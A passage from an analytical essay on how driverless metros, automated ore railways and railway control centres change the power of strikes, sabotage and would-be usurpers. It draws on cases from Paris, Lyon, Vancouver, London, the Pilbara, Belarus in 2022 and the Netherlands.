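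In a typical modern system, each train constantly reports its position by radio. A computer beside the track works out how far the train can safely go, usually to a point just behind the train in front, and a computer on board accelerates and brakes within that limit. The limit moves forward as the train in front does, so the line doesn't need fixed block sections and trains can run closer together. The planned line 15 around Paris should eventually have a train every 106 or even 90 seconds. An interlocking still protects the points.

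At a station, the train stops with its doors opposite a matching set on the platform edge. Both sets open together, and the train cannot leave until both have closed. The platform doors also keep people off the track, so the train doesn't need a driver to watch for them.

The line's control room staff handle whatever the equipment can't. They add or remove trains, watch the cameras, talk to passengers and respond to alarms. On Lyon's line B, a device brakes a departing train if it senses that the train is dragging something caught in a door. A controller then checks the video to make sure nobody is near the doors and releases the train remotely. According to RATP Dev Lyon's *Présentation et REX sur le dispositif d'anti-entraînement sur le métro de Lyon*, the device has triggered 2,500 times since 2022, or about twice a day if the count covers three years. Each time, the danger had passed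 before the controller looked. The usual cause was a passenger on board tugging at a trapped bag strap or piece of clothing. Each alarm still holds up a train until somebody clears it, so if the control room were unstaffed, a trapped bag strap could stop the line within a day.

Driverless metros still need roving staff, who go out to stalled trains, drive them by hand if necessary, and lead passengers out through the tunnel. *Etude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques*, by France's metro safety authority, STRMTG, reports mass evacuations on all three driverless Paris lines and on a suburban line between 2016 and 2023, some involving several thousand people. Maintainers look after the trains and track, as on any metro, and also the platform doors, radios and computers. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international subsidiary, RATP Dev, lists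 cybersecurity and system integration among the jobs that automation creates, and "independence from driver availability" among its benefits.

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had 2,279 km of driverless metro, or 11% of the world's metro network by length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). The driverless length had grown by 75% in three years, and two-thirds of the total was in Asia and the Pacific. Riyadh has since opened 176 km, so the world total in late 2026 is probably at least 2,500 km. Riyadh's is the longest driverless network in any city, according to Hilotin, in *List*. Most cities with a driverless line also have lines with drivers. UITP's *Explore Public Transport Data from 53 Cities Worldwide* lists only five cities whose whole metro is driverless: Doha, Vancouver, Copenhagen, Dubai and Sydney.

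### Line 4 before and after

Paris is a good place to measure the effect of removing drivers because one company runs lines with and without drivers, and it converted an old line between two large strikes. Line 4, the second busiest, had drivers during the pension strikes of 2019 and has been fully driverless since 17 December 2023. The table compares the forecasts in RATP's *Mouvement social le vendredi 13 septembre 2019* (2019) and RATP's *Cross-sector industrial action* (2025). The Connexion's *Public transport strike to cripple Paris* lists the lines that closed in 2019.

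| Line | 13 September 2019 | 18 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 14 (driverless on both dates) | Normal | Normal |
| 4 (driverless only in 2025) | One train in three, peak hours only | Normal |
| 7 | One train in three, peak hours only | One train in three, peak hours only |
| 8 | One train in three on part of the line, peak hours only | One in three in the morning and one in five in the evening, on part of the line |
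| 9 | One train in four on parts of the line, peak hours only | One train in three, peak hours only |
| The ten other lines | Closed | Between one train in five and one in two, for limited hours |

Peak hours were three hours in the morning and three in the evening. If about 40% of the day's trains normally run in those six hours, line 4 was due to run about 13% of its usual service in 2019, compared with full service in 2025.

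The 2025 strike was clearly smaller, since no line closed, and that could explain some of the improvement. But line 7, which still had drivers in 2025, had the same forecast on both dates. Line 4 would probably have run about one train in three again if it had kept its drivers, so its conversion seems to explain most of the improvement.

RATP also chose which lines to staff. For the next big strike, on 5 December 2019, it was concentrating its staff on the two suburban lines it ran and on metro lines 1, 4, 7, 9 and 14, according to its *Mouvement social* (2019). Line 4 was again due to run one train in three, but only because it had priority. It might otherwise have closed like most of the others, so the comparison probably understates what conversion achieved. But the driverless lines 1 and 14 had priority too, so they evidently needed staff that RATP could not be sure of having.

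These are all forecasts, and they are least reliable for the driverless lines. French law requires drivers to declare 48 hours ahead that they will strike, so RATP knows roughly how many it will have. Both times in 2019, it warned that staff in some other jobs had no such duty and could join at the last moment. Lines 1 and 14 kept running throughout the weeks-long strike that began on 5 December. Even with normal service in 2025, RATP planned to close ten stations all day, including Bastille and Concorde, both on line 1.

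Line 4 probably needs about 40 trains at its busiest, so it used to need about 40 drivers at once and several times as many over a week. Its control room and roving teams might now total 15 or 20 people at a time. These are guesses, but a usurper who wanted the capital to look normal would clearly need to find fewer people. Those people would be harder to do without, though. Driverless operation makes metro staff more like signallers, in that a few absences from the control room can close the whole line, whereas a missing driver stops only one train.

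### What happened to the drivers

Line 1 was the first old Paris metro line to switch to driverless trains, in 2011 and 2012. RATP began talking to the unions years ahead and did not dismiss the drivers. It moved most of them to other lines and retrained others, some for the control room, where the new jobs reportedly carry a supervisory grade above a driver's. RATP Dev now recommends that other cities do much the same by involving staff early and telling them what jobs they will have afterwards.

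The slow pace of conversion must have made such promises easier to keep. Automating a working line takes about ten years, with most of the work done at night, according to Île-de-France Mobilités. In that time, a good share of any workforce retires or changes jobs. On line 4, engineers had to raise and strengthen the platforms, fit more than five kilometres of platform doors in 29 stations, and replace the control room, according to RATP's *La ligne 4 automatisée entre dans une nouvelle ère* (2024). The work cost about €480 million. Because conversion takes so long, a usurper facing a strike could run trains without drivers only on lines that were already automated.

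The rank of control room staff may also help keep the lines open. Supervisors broke the American air traffic controllers' strike in 1981, and managers kept Britain's signals working in 2022. If people of similar rank run the Paris control rooms, they may be less inclined to strike than drivers are, and RATP may find it easier to cover for those who do. This is only a possible explanation, and rank would matter less in a coup, when staff at any level might object to the people giving the orders.

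### Why strikes close the Docklands Light Railway

The Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since it opened in east London in 1987, but its trains have always carried an attendant. The trade website Railway Technology described the attendant's job in 2022 as helping passengers, checking tickets and taking control in an emergency. The attendant also closes the doors and dispatches the train at each station, which makes the railway GoA3. The stations have no platform doors, so somebody has to check that people are clear of the train before it leaves.

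Every train on the Docklands Light Railway needs an attendant, just as a train on line 7 in Paris needs a driver. Members of the RMT union struck over pay on 9 and 11 September 2025, and no trains ran on either day. A 48-hour strike in November 2015, over issues including working conditions and the use of outside contractors, also closed the railway. The RMT has members in other jobs there, so other staff may also have been missing, but the attendants' absence alone would have been enough to stop the trains.

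Although attendants should be easier to replace than drivers, the operator did not find enough stand-ins to run even a reduced service. The Docklands trains are more automated than those on line 7, which RATP still expected to run at one-third of its usual frequency a week later. As long as each train needed somebody on board, the number of staff who joined the strike evidently mattered more than the grade of automation.

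### Lyon, Lille and Vancouver

Lyon has the opposite pattern to Paris. Line D has been driverless since the early 1990s, and line B became driverless after new trains arrived, as Keolis Lyon (2021), its operator at the time, had announced. Lines A and C still have drivers. In November 2026 a branch of the CGT, one of France's largest union confederations, called two metro strikes to demand a pay rise of €200 a month.

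For the first strike, on 5 November, the operator expected to close lines B, C and D all day and run only line A, according to mLyon's *Grève des TCL jeudi à Lyon, trois métros à l’arrêt* (2026). Service was apparently worse than that. Lyon Mag's *Grève TCL à Lyon le 20 novembre* (2026) reports that the strike halted the metro, and the CGT claimed a total stoppage. For the second strike, on 20 November, the operator again expected to close B, C and D all day. Line A was due to run from early afternoon until 8 p.m., with a train about every three minutes at the busiest times, according to mLyon's *Grève TCL vendredi* (2026) and Lyon Mag's *Grève TCL à Lyon* (2026). Under this plan, both driverless lines would be shut while a line with drivers ran for half a day.

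Neither outlet says which jobs the strikers held, but an earlier dispute suggests an explanation. Le Bonbon's *A strike threatens to paralyze the TCL network in Lyon* (2025) reported that, ahead of an unofficial strike on all the metro lines in November 2025, insiders expected line D to suffer most because a shortage of intervention teams would make even minor breakdowns hard to deal with. When a train breaks down on line A, the driver is already on board and can often fix it, or at least keep the passengers calm and lead them out. On line D, staff have to reach the train first. If the teams are missing, it is probably safer not to start the trains. A driverless line may thus depend on its roving staff more than a driven line does.

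Lyon's control-room staff have also used their position, striking for an hour a day over staffing in November 2018. Line B's conversion was going to add a fourth traffic management system to the three they already worked with. They wanted more people to run it safely, while the company wanted to vary the number on duty by season, day and hour. According to CGT's *Les régulateurs du métro de Lyon en grève pour la sécurité* (2018), every one of them took part. This is the union's own count, but complete support is much easier to get from one control room than from hundreds of drivers. Crisis24's *France* (2018), a travel-risk bulletin, warned of delays and reduced service during two periods on the evening of 16 November. The controllers disrupted the metro, but it is less clear that they ever stopped it on their own.

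In Lille, where both metro lines are driverless, a strike on 21 June 2024 was expected to affect only one of them. Line 2 was to have no service until 3 p.m. and then run on only part of its route, while line 1 would have a train every two and a half minutes, according to Roubaix XL's *[Infos grève] Perturbations majeures sur le réseau Ilévia ce vendredi 21 Juin* (2024). The absent staff may have been needed only on line 2, or the operator may have had enough staff for one line and chosen line 1.

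Vancouver is the clearest case of a driverless system that workers in other jobs could shut down. In December 2019 a union representing about 900 SkyTrain attendants, control operators, maintainers and other staff gave notice of a three-day shutdown (CUPE, *SkyTrain strike to begin with full shutdown on Tuesday*). *Trains* magazine reported that the strike would close the two lines they worked on and leave the third unaffected. The company reached a deal early on the morning the strike was due to begin, according to the local labour council's notice *Possible SkyTrain Strike* (VDLC, 2019). The threat was credible because the union had shut SkyTrain for a day more than twenty years before.

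In January 2024, about 180 supervisors in Vancouver's bus and ferry operations, none of whom worked on SkyTrain, went on strike and asked for permission to picket its stations. A full SkyTrain shutdown would probably have followed, according to CTV News' *Bus drivers being used as 'cannon fodder' during Metro Vancouver transit strike*. Daily Hive's *Union representing Metro Vancouver bus and SeaBus workers threatens strike* explains that workers in the other unions would not cross picket lines. Mediation averted the shutdown in early February. The same custom probably helped the North Western's telegraphers in 1962. Driverless trains remove one group of workers who might respect a picket, but controllers and maintainers can still do so. The strike also shows that supervisory rank does not guarantee loyalty to the employer.

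### "Prisoners of the unions"

British politicians have promoted driverless trains explicitly as a way to weaken strikes. Boris Johnson promised them on the London Underground when he ran for a second term as mayor in 2012, and as prime minister a decade later he still argued that they would stop the railways being "prisoners of the unions". His transport secretary, Grant Shapps, made work on the idea a condition of emergency funding for Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, in 2021 and again in 2022. Railway Technology covered the dispute during the summer 2022 strikes.

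TfL had already estimated, in a document leaked in 2020, that converting the whole network would cost more than £7 billion, or £5.6 billion after extra revenue and savings, and judged it poor value for money. The drivers' union ASLEF said this proved that driverless Tube trains were a "politically-driven fantasy". Sadiq Khan, the Labour mayor, called the plan a gross misuse of taxpayers' money, and a spokesperson put the cost at tens of billions. Supporters of the plan thought TfL's estimates exaggerated. TfL had some reason to make an unwelcome condition look expensive, but converting Paris's line 4, which has 29 stations, cost about €480 million, and the Underground has more than 270 stations, many of them harder to convert.

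The engineering difficulties are mostly in the tunnels and platforms. Many Paris stations are close together and near the surface, with both tracks in one tunnel, and some lines have walkways at the side. London's deep lines have a separate narrow tunnel for each track, no walkway, and as much as two kilometres between stations. Evacuating a stalled train is therefore slower, and without a driver there would be nobody on board to start the evacuation. Platform doors are also hard to fit because the platforms vary in height and in distance from the train. Engineers could solve these problems, and TfL could make some of the improvements without removing any drivers.

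The unions' other argument is safety. In 2012 a driver on London's Jubilee line, which is GoA2, noticed a child's hand reaching up from the track after the system had cleared the train to leave. Platform doors, which a few Jubilee line stations already have, would probably have prevented the incident. In Yokohama in 2019 a driverless train set off in the wrong direction, hit the buffers and injured more than a dozen people. When Washington's metro considered driverless trains in 2025, union leaders recalled a 2009 collision that killed nine people after a faulty circuit made a stopped train undetectable. They said that the driver, who was among the dead, had saved lives by braking, according to People's World's *Transit union's D.C. local slams 'dangerous' driverless trains plan* (2025). But driverless metros have run for more than forty years with few serious accidents. The safety case for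 keeping drivers seems strongest on old lines without platform doors.

Johnson was partly right about strikes. If Line 4 had still had drivers, it would probably have run only about a third of its trains, for six hours, on 18 September 2025. But removing drivers would not have kept the Underground open in March 2022. RMT strikes closed nearly all of it for two days, even though ASLEF, which represents more of the drivers, was not on strike. Many of the strikers worked in stations, and British fire regulations require a minimum number of staff at stations below ground. TfL expected driverless trains to cut its staff costs by only 10% to 20%. If the workers who left earned about the average, at least four in five of the Underground's workers would remain and could still strike.

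## Driverless ore trains in Western Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trains (GoA4) across the Pilbara, a desert region in north-western Australia. Recovering a stalled train there can take many hours, whereas someone can usually walk to a stalled driverless metro train. Rio Tinto's rival BHP hauls iron ore from the same region to the same coast with a driver on every train. In February 2024, BHP's drivers won a 20% pay rise after threatening to stop work for a day. Rio Tinto still needs drivers, but its trains no longer depend on them in the same way.

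### One train from mine to port

Rio Tinto calls its driverless train system AutoHaul. The company's December 2018 statement, *World first autonomous trains deployed*, describes about 200 locomotives on more than 1,700 km of track, linking 16 mines to four port terminals. RailAdvent reports that a 166 km branch to a new mine later extended the network to 1,866 km. A typical train has two or three locomotives and about 240 wagons, is 2.4 km long, and carries some 28,500 tonnes of ore worth about $3 million, according to *Rio Tinto Autohaul in the Pilbara* (Busson, 2019). Busson leads the Western Australian district of the Mining and Energy Union, which represents the drivers.

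The company approved the project in 2012 for $518 million and hoped to run its first driverless train in 2014. The first trip with nobody on board took place in October 2017, the safety regulator gave its approval in May 2018, and the whole system was working by the end of that year, at a cost of $940 million.

A journey starts under the loading equipment at a mine. Rio Tinto planned for trains to load and unload automatically, according to MIT Technology Review, and staff at its operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km to the south, control some plant and port functions remotely. A controller in Perth sets the train's route. Computers on board and in Perth then drive the train, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

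The average round trip is about 800 km and takes 40 hours, including loading and unloading. The network has 42 public level crossings, all with cameras. Another 61 crossings serve farms and maintenance roads, and Rio Tinto had to train people in new procedures for using them. Drivers still do the shunting at the port, and maintainers look after the track, signals, locomotives and wagons throughout the network.

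Before automation, a driver could run out of legal working hours halfway to the port, and the train might wait a couple of hours for a replacement. An automated train needs no one on the main line unless something goes wrong, in which case a driver has to travel to it. Busson said that drivers were sitting in remote depots with little to do except wait for trains that needed resetting.

Controllers in the same building in Perth also direct much of the mining. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports that they guide more than 360 self-driving trucks and nearly 40 drills. A walkout or a serious fault at the centre could therefore stop the mines and the railway at the same time, whereas a drivers' strike could stop the mines only after their stockpiles were full.

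### What became of the drivers

Rio Tinto had about 500 train drivers in 2012, according to City AM's *Rio Tinto aims for driverless trains growth*. The newspaper expected at least half to lose their current jobs and the rest to work on the 20% of the network that would still need drivers. It is unclear how many remain. Rio Tinto promised to retrain people and said in 2018 that it expected no redundancies from AutoHaul in 2019. Lido Costa, the company's principal engineer for the project, later said that the workforce was ageing, that some drivers left because the work was changing, and that the company focused on keeping enough drivers for shunting and recovery.

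The union was hostile at first. In *Rio Tinto plans world-first driverless rail network* (2012), a union official dismissed the company's claim of a skills shortage as propaganda and said the plan was about profit. By 2019 Busson accepted automation but objected to how managers had handled it. He said many workers believed the company was using disciplinary procedures to push people out instead of paying them redundancy, and that the union had fought an unprecedented number of unfair dismissal cases. This is one side's account, but it could explain how a workforce might shrink without official redundancies.

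Busson also worried that drivers would lose their skills. Rio Tinto proposed to keep them in practice on simulators, but Busson wanted them to drive real trains regularly so that the railway could still run if the automatic system failed. A shortage of practised drivers would be hard to fix quickly. Training a novice to drive an ore train takes about 18 months, and retraining a driver from a city railway takes about 12, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio's robot trains return*.

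Rio Tinto approved AutoHaul soon after losing a court case to the drivers' union, but the head of its Pilbara operations denied that the two were connected. The denial is fairly plausible. Drivers were scarce during the mining boom, the company wanted to expand output by 60%, and Pilbara unions had been losing ground for decades. The Evatt Foundation's *Prophets & profits* dates their decline from the mid-1980s, long before the first driverless ore trains. Before the decline, the unions had controlled rosters and overtime, and employers had resigned themselves to frequent strikes.

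### The strike BHP avoided

BHP's railway connects five mines to Port Hedland, the world's largest iron ore export hub, over more than 1,000 km of track. In October 2023 nearly 350 of its rail workers approved stoppages of up to 24 hours, according to Engineering News' *BHP Australia iron-ore rail workers approve industrial action plans*. They started with a milder action in November, when drivers began refusing to use an app for roster changes, so managers had to contact each of them individually.

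In February the drivers gave notice of a 24-hour strike on the 16th. The Mining and Energy Union's *BHP iron ore drivers give notice of 24-hour stoppage* (2024) adds that for the following week they would run some trains at no more than 30 km/h and refuse to drive trains carrying fuel or maintenance materials. BHP's limits were 60 km/h for loaded trains and 75 km/h for empty ones. Since one ore train can't easily overtake another, a few slow drivers could have delayed every train behind them. BHP would also have found it hard to replace drivers who were at work and driving safely.

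A full strike would have been expensive. When an accident closed part of the railway for five days in 2018, BHP lost about 4 million tonnes of output, or 800,000 tonnes a day. At the price implied by Busson's figures, that is about $80 million of ore a day, although BHP could have made up some of it later. The agreement under negotiation covered about 580 drivers, shunters and trainees, about 150 of whom were on shift at any time, according to Bloomberg's *BHP Iron Ore Train Drivers Plan 24-Hour Strike for Friday*. BHP said it had contingency plans but didn't reveal them.

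BHP and its train drivers reached a deal on 15 February 2024, the day before a planned strike. BHP offered a 20% pay rise and guaranteed bonuses, according to the Mining and Energy Union's *Train drivers rebuild union power in the Pilbara* (2024). The strike would have been the first in the region's iron ore industry in 15 years. The drivers could presumably have stopped the ore trains at any time in those years, so their success in 2024 probably owed a lot to better organisation.

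BHP does not seem to have responded by automating. People were still driving its trains two weeks later, when two trains collided near Port Hedland (ATSB, *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B*, 2024). The company has apparently announced no switch to driverless trains since. If the 580 workers earned A$250,000 each, which is a guess, the pay rise cost about A$29 million a year. AutoHaul cost A$1.36 billion, nearly fifty times that annual amount. One pay dispute would hardly justify spending that much, though a series of long strikes might.

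Rio Tinto's rail workers approved their own new agreement on the day BHP settled, with 94% turnout and 90% of votes in favour. The agreement guaranteed regular pay increases and ended performance-based pay reviews. Drivers can evidently still bargain on an automated railway, but nobody knows how long the trains would keep running during a strike. The agreement lasts until March 2028, according to FairWorkMate's *Rio Tinto Iron Ore*, and Australian law generally forbids strikes while an agreement is in force.

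### The train that Perth derailed

The accident that cost BHP those 4 million tonnes began on 5 November 2018, when a cable connector between two wagons disconnected on a loaded train 2.9 km long. The electronic brakes stopped the train on a steep slope. The driver got out to apply the handbrakes, wagon by wagon, but had not moved a lever in the cab that would have held the train with its conventional air brakes as well. The electronic units on the wagons were now on battery power. After 60 minutes they released the brakes, as designed, and the train rolled away with nobody on board.

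ATSB's official investigation, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), describes how controllers in Perth set a signal to red to stop the train. This should have triggered the brakes, but the train's protection system had no effect on the failed electronic brakes. The controllers told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move to safety. The runaway reached 162 km/h. About 40 minutes after it started moving, the controllers set the points ahead to send it onto the other track. It was going much too fast to cross safely and derailed at 144 km/h. The crash destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and about 2 km of track, but injured nobody.

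BHP's control centre had five desks, and the one responsible for this train covered nearly 200 km of line. From 1,500 km away, a controller at that desk did damage similar to what had taken gangs of railwaymen with tools in 1917, when they wrecked the track ahead of Kornilov's troops. But derailing the train at the points worked only because its brakes had failed. The protection system would normally slow a working train before it reached them. A controller who wanted to stop a troop train could more easily hold it at a red signal or send it the wrong way.

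The controllers also depended on people beside the track to tell them what was happening. Six minutes after the brakes released, they learned from the driver of an empty train nearby that the other train was moving. A track gang they had sent to help with the handbrakes had been applying them to the empty train by mistake, and its driver did not report this to Perth for another 18 minutes. On Rio Tinto's railway there might have been no driver nearby to report either problem.

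### Clearing up after driverless trains

On 11 February 2024, 38 wagons of an empty driverless Rio Tinto train derailed about 120 km from the port of Dampier. Traffic continued on the line's second track, but trains had to take turns using it (Shaw, 2024, *Rio Tinto's autonomous train has derailed in Western Australia*).

A collision three months later was more disruptive. The Mining and Energy Union's *'A catastrophic failure of safety systems'* (2024) gives the workers' account. At about 8 p.m. on 12 May, a driverless train broke in two as it crossed a summit, leaving 222 loaded wagons behind. Drivers set out from two depots, and another brought three relief locomotives from the port at Cape Lambert. One driver took the front part of the train away. Shortly after midnight, six people were working at the other end of the stranded wagons when they heard a mayday call on the radio. About 13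 minutes later, a second driverless train hit the wagons from behind, derailing its three locomotives.

The union believes a controller sent a command meant for the relief locomotives to the second train, allowing it to approach the wagons. A supervisor was supposed to check such commands, and a driver on board could have noticed the mistake. Rio Tinto suspended the procedure but maintained AutoHaul was safe. It also said nobody had been nearby, which is hard to reconcile with the union's detailed account. The rail safety regulator at first described the moving train as the one sent to recover the wagons. Rio Tinto's statement that a fully loaded driverless train hit the wagons fits the union's account better.

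The first track reopened four days after the collision and the second a day later, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). Even before the collision, dealing with a broken coupling had taken at least seven people, most of them qualified to drive. The union says such breaks are common at that summit. If the recovery drivers were on strike, the next break could block one track until Rio Tinto found managers who could still drive, and a second break in the wrong place could close the line.

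### Why it works in the Pilbara

Rio Tinto owns the mines, the track, the trains and the port terminals, so it could choose one system and fit it to every locomotive. On many national railways, one organisation owns the track and dozens of others run trains on it. All of those operators would have to buy compatible equipment before the line could run without drivers, and each might reasonably question paying for equipment that would also benefit others.

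Hauling ore also makes automation easier, because the trains are nearly identical and shuttle between a few fixed places. A stalled ore train can wait for hours because it has no passengers to evacuate. A national railway mixes express trains, slow freight and crowded commuter trains, many of which stop at platforms without screen doors.

Few people or vehicles cross the line. The Pilbara network had about one crossing, public or private, for every 17 km of track, while Britain has roughly one for every 3 km of route. Even so, Costa recalled that convincing the regulator was among the hardest parts of the project, and Rio Tinto hired independent safety assessors in four countries.

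The railway would be of little use for moving troops, since it runs between mines and ports. Its value to a usurper would be the money from the ore, which provided about two-thirds of Rio Tinto's global profits in 2019. To keep that money coming, a usurper would need the controllers in Perth, the recovery drivers, the maintainers, and workers at the ports and power stations. Some of these groups are now organising at BHP, where unions have sought bargaining rights for port workers and high-voltage electricity staff, according to a 2026 briefing from DEWR, Australia's employment department.

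Soldiers who occupied the operations centre in Perth would still need drivers to recover a train with a broken coupling 1,500 km away. Most of those drivers fly in from across Australia, according to Busson. BHP ran short of drivers in 2021, when Western Australia largely closed its border during the pandemic, according to Argus Media's *BHP faces potential W Australian iron ore train strike* (2022). Coup leaders who closed the airports on the first day could unintentionally cause the same shortage.

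## Belarus, 2020 to 2022, and what happens when a control centre fails

In early 2022, opponents of Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, attacked the state railway's computers and burned signalling equipment to hold up Russian military trains. The attacks were the nearest modern parallel to the railwaymen's resistance of August 1917, but the Belarusian railway kept running. In June 2023, with no attacker involved, a faulty part in a computer link stopped nearly every train around Amsterdam for more than fourteen hours. Much of the difference probably came from what each railway could fall back on.

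### The strikes of 2020

Lukashenko had been in power for 26 years when officials declared him the winner of the presidential election of 9 August 2020. Few outside observers believed the result. Huge crowds protested, the police responded with mass arrests and beatings, and workers at state-owned factories and mines went on strike. Mediazona's *Strike, exile, arrest* (2021) describes two waves of strikes, one in mid-August and one in the autumn, when the opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya called for a nationwide stoppage. Both fell far short of the organisers' hopes.

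The authorities targeted strikers individually. According to Amnesty International (2021), workers at the Zhlobin steelworks blocked access to the plant for three hours on 17 August, then learned that investigators had opened a criminal case against them. Vadzim Laptsik, a senior specialist at the plant, lost his job the following January and had to leave the country. A member of the strike committee at Belaruskali, the state potash company, said men dragged him out of his car in handcuffs and took him to the KGB, the Belarusian security service (Global Voices' *Belarusian labour activists pressured as political crisis drags on* (2020)). The mines were working again by the end of August, and the committee's spokesman said the authorities were threatening mass dismissals. On the day Tsikhanouskaya's strike began, police detained workers at the chemical company Grodno Azot from 7 a.m., before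 they could join it. Amnesty International counted at least 100 arrests that day.

It is unclear how many railway workers took part. Some probably did, but most drivers and signallers must have stayed at work, because the trains kept running. A few dozen absent signallers could have closed several main lines, at least until managers found replacements. But a signaller who walks out while the railway is running is very easy to identify, and Belarusian signallers worked for the state.

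The railwaymen of 1917 had a national union that could telegraph the whole network, and a legal government had ordered them to stop the trains. In Belarus the official unions did not help. A worker told Amnesty International that union officials had also hoped for change, until officers from the interior ministry and the KGB told them how to behave. Tsikhanouskaya was in exile and controlled no ministry. Lukashenko also needed the railway much less than Kornilov had, because the riot police were already in the cities. A rail strike would have hurt the economy and perhaps forced him to negotiate, but it would not have kept the police off the streets of Minsk.

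### The attacks on the railway's computers

The Cyber Partisans, a hacker group, formed during the protests. NDTV reports that the group says it has 20 to 30 members from Belarus's IT industry. On 24 January 2022, while Russia was moving troops into Belarus, officially for exercises, the group announced that it had encrypted some of the railway's servers, databases and workstations. It offered the keys in return for an end to the Russian military presence and the release of 50 political prisoners who needed medical care (The Record's *Cyber Partisans hacktivists claim credit for cyberattack on Belarusian Railways*). The hackers said they had left automation and safety systems alone to avoid accidents (also reported in Global Voices' *Belarusian cyberactivists claim railway system hack to protest Russian troop movements*, 2022).

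The railway confirmed only that its websites were down and that it had stopped selling tickets online for "technical reasons". *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2023) also reports garbled information screens at stations near Minsk, long queues, and trains that halted in several cities. The reports of halted trains come from railway employees and social media posts, so they are plausible but hard to check. The attack did not achieve its main aim. The Russian troops stayed, and on 24 February some of them invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

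A few days later the Cyber Partisans announced a second attack, which they said had forced the railway to control trains by hand and would slow them down without endangering anyone. Sergei Voitehowich, a former railway employee who helped run an online forum for railway workers, told Fortune (2022) that the hackers had damaged a traffic control system and disrupted trains, especially at a junction between Minsk and Orsha. Voitehowich was not neutral, but he did not present the attack as a great success. The railway had restored the control system by 27 February, the fourth day of the invasion, so the damage to traffic control lasted a few days at most. Ticket sales and websites were still down at that point.

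Manual operation works roughly as it did before control centres. A dispatcher who can no longer follow the trains on a screen telephones the stations, where staff set the points and give each driver permission to proceed. Traffic becomes slower and mistakes become more likely, but the railway can run without the computers that the hackers had damaged, as long as it has people at the stations. Belarus, like other former Soviet countries, still had duty staff at many stations, so it could probably operate this way without bringing in many extra people. Most of the station staff evidently did the work.

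### The railway partisans

Other Belarusians attacked the signalling itself, mostly by burning relay cabinets, the trackside boxes that house signalling equipment. When a cabinet stops working, the signals that depend on it turn red, and trains can continue only slowly, under fallback operation.

Suppose a burned cabinet affects 10 km of line, on which only one train at a time may travel in each direction. A train clears the section in 10 minutes at 60 km/h but takes 30 minutes at 20 km/h, so the line can carry about two trains an hour each way instead of six. That would badly disrupt a busy passenger service, but almost 50 trains a day could still run each way, which is plenty for military supplies if the railway cancels other traffic. Several damaged sections on one route would lengthen each journey without reducing the number of trains much further.

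Activists counted at least 12 acts of sabotage on the railway in February and March 2022, according to Motolko Help's *Rail partisans from Babruisk were sentenced*. The length of any delays is much harder to establish. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, credits the partisans with an invaluable role in delaying Russian military transport. But according to an emergency services bulletin cited by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), the fire near Asipovichy damaged equipment without delaying any trains. The partisans' supporters had reason to exaggerate the delays, and the Belarusian government had reason to hide them. Most of the invading troops had also arrived before the sabotage began, so it could affect mainly their supplies and reinforcements. The attacks may well have added to Russia's supply problems north of Kyiv, but a dozen attacks on more than 5,000 km of railway could not have caused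 most of those problems.

The courts punished the partisans as terrorists and, in most cases, traitors.

| Place | What prosecutors alleged | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Svietlahorsk | Burning a relay cabinet on 28 February | 23, 22 and 21 years |
| Asipovichy | Burning two signalling cabinets in March | 22 years each for two men, 18 months for a third who failed to report them |
| Mazyr | Buying materials for firebombs and planning to damage the railway | 16 and 14 years |
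| Stoupcy | Burning logs on the track on 2 March | 11 years |

Espreso's *Belarusian "rail partisans" were given more than 20 years in prison* reports the Svietlahorsk prison sentences. The three-month trial took place behind closed doors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lukashenka regime sentences Belarusian “railway partisans” to 20+ years in prison* (2022), so nobody outside the court knows how the men pleaded. Police shot one of the Asipovichy men in the leg. They also severely beat Siarhei Hlebka, the man from Stoupcy, according to Global Voices' *Lives interrupted* (2022). Police had arrested the two men from Mazyr by the end of February. The accusations against them in Pozirk's *Mazyr rail partisans get lengthy prison terms* include monitoring Russian equipment and painting anti-Russian graffiti, but no completed attack on the railway.

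Sabotage takes far fewer people than a strike, and they don't have to work for the railway. But repair crews can replace a burnt signalling cabinet, and signallers and drivers can keep trains running until they do. Kornilov's trains stayed stuck because railwaymen all along the line also refused to help. In Belarus a small group did the damage while the rest of the workforce, willingly or out of fear, kept the trains moving. If maintainers had refused to go out, or drivers had refused to pass the red signals, the same fires could have closed a line for days.

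### A Sunday without Dutch trains

Richer railways with newer equipment have stopped more completely, and for more ordinary reasons. On 3 April 2022, NS, which runs most Dutch passenger trains, cancelled its domestic service nationwide from about noon until the next morning. It had lost the systems that show where its trains and crews are and let planners reassign them. The signals were still working, as a member of parliament later pointed out (Computable).

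*Digitaal gestrand* (COT Instituut voor Veiligheids- en Crisismanagement, 2022) evaluated the day for NS. The systems failed at 9:37 a.m., but trains could still follow the timetable as long as nothing else went wrong. At about 11 a.m., staff at the national operations centre in Utrecht agreed to stop the service if an incident forced changes to the plan. At 11:54 an overhead wire broke near Hoofddorp, on one of the busiest lines in the country, and Utrecht and Schiphol soon had no room for arriving trains. Staff sent the trains to stations where passengers could get off, and stopped the service there.

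A component failed without reporting an error. Bell Labs Consulting (2022), which investigated the technical cause, found that NS had no monitoring for this kind of fault, so nothing triggered the automatic switch to backup equipment. Specialists made the switch at 12:40, but by then the data was out of date, and correcting it took until after 9 p.m.

NS had also lost its manual fallback. Staff at regional control posts used to track stranded trains and crews by hand on a physical "code red table". By 2022 the tables were gone, and COT judged that they would no longer have worked because the timetable had become too complex and its management too centralised. NS had no plan for a simple shuttle service between large stations either. It drew up emergency timetables afterwards, and outside experts reviewed them in *Afhandeling storingen en hervatten vervoersdiensten door NS*.

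International services and the smaller regional companies kept running that Sunday. They had fewer trains and simpler timetables, so their staff could make changes by hand. A usurper with 40 troop trains could probably do the same, since planners could keep track of 40 trains and their crews on paper. A failure that stops a national passenger service might therefore barely slow an army.

### The night Amsterdam's control centre failed

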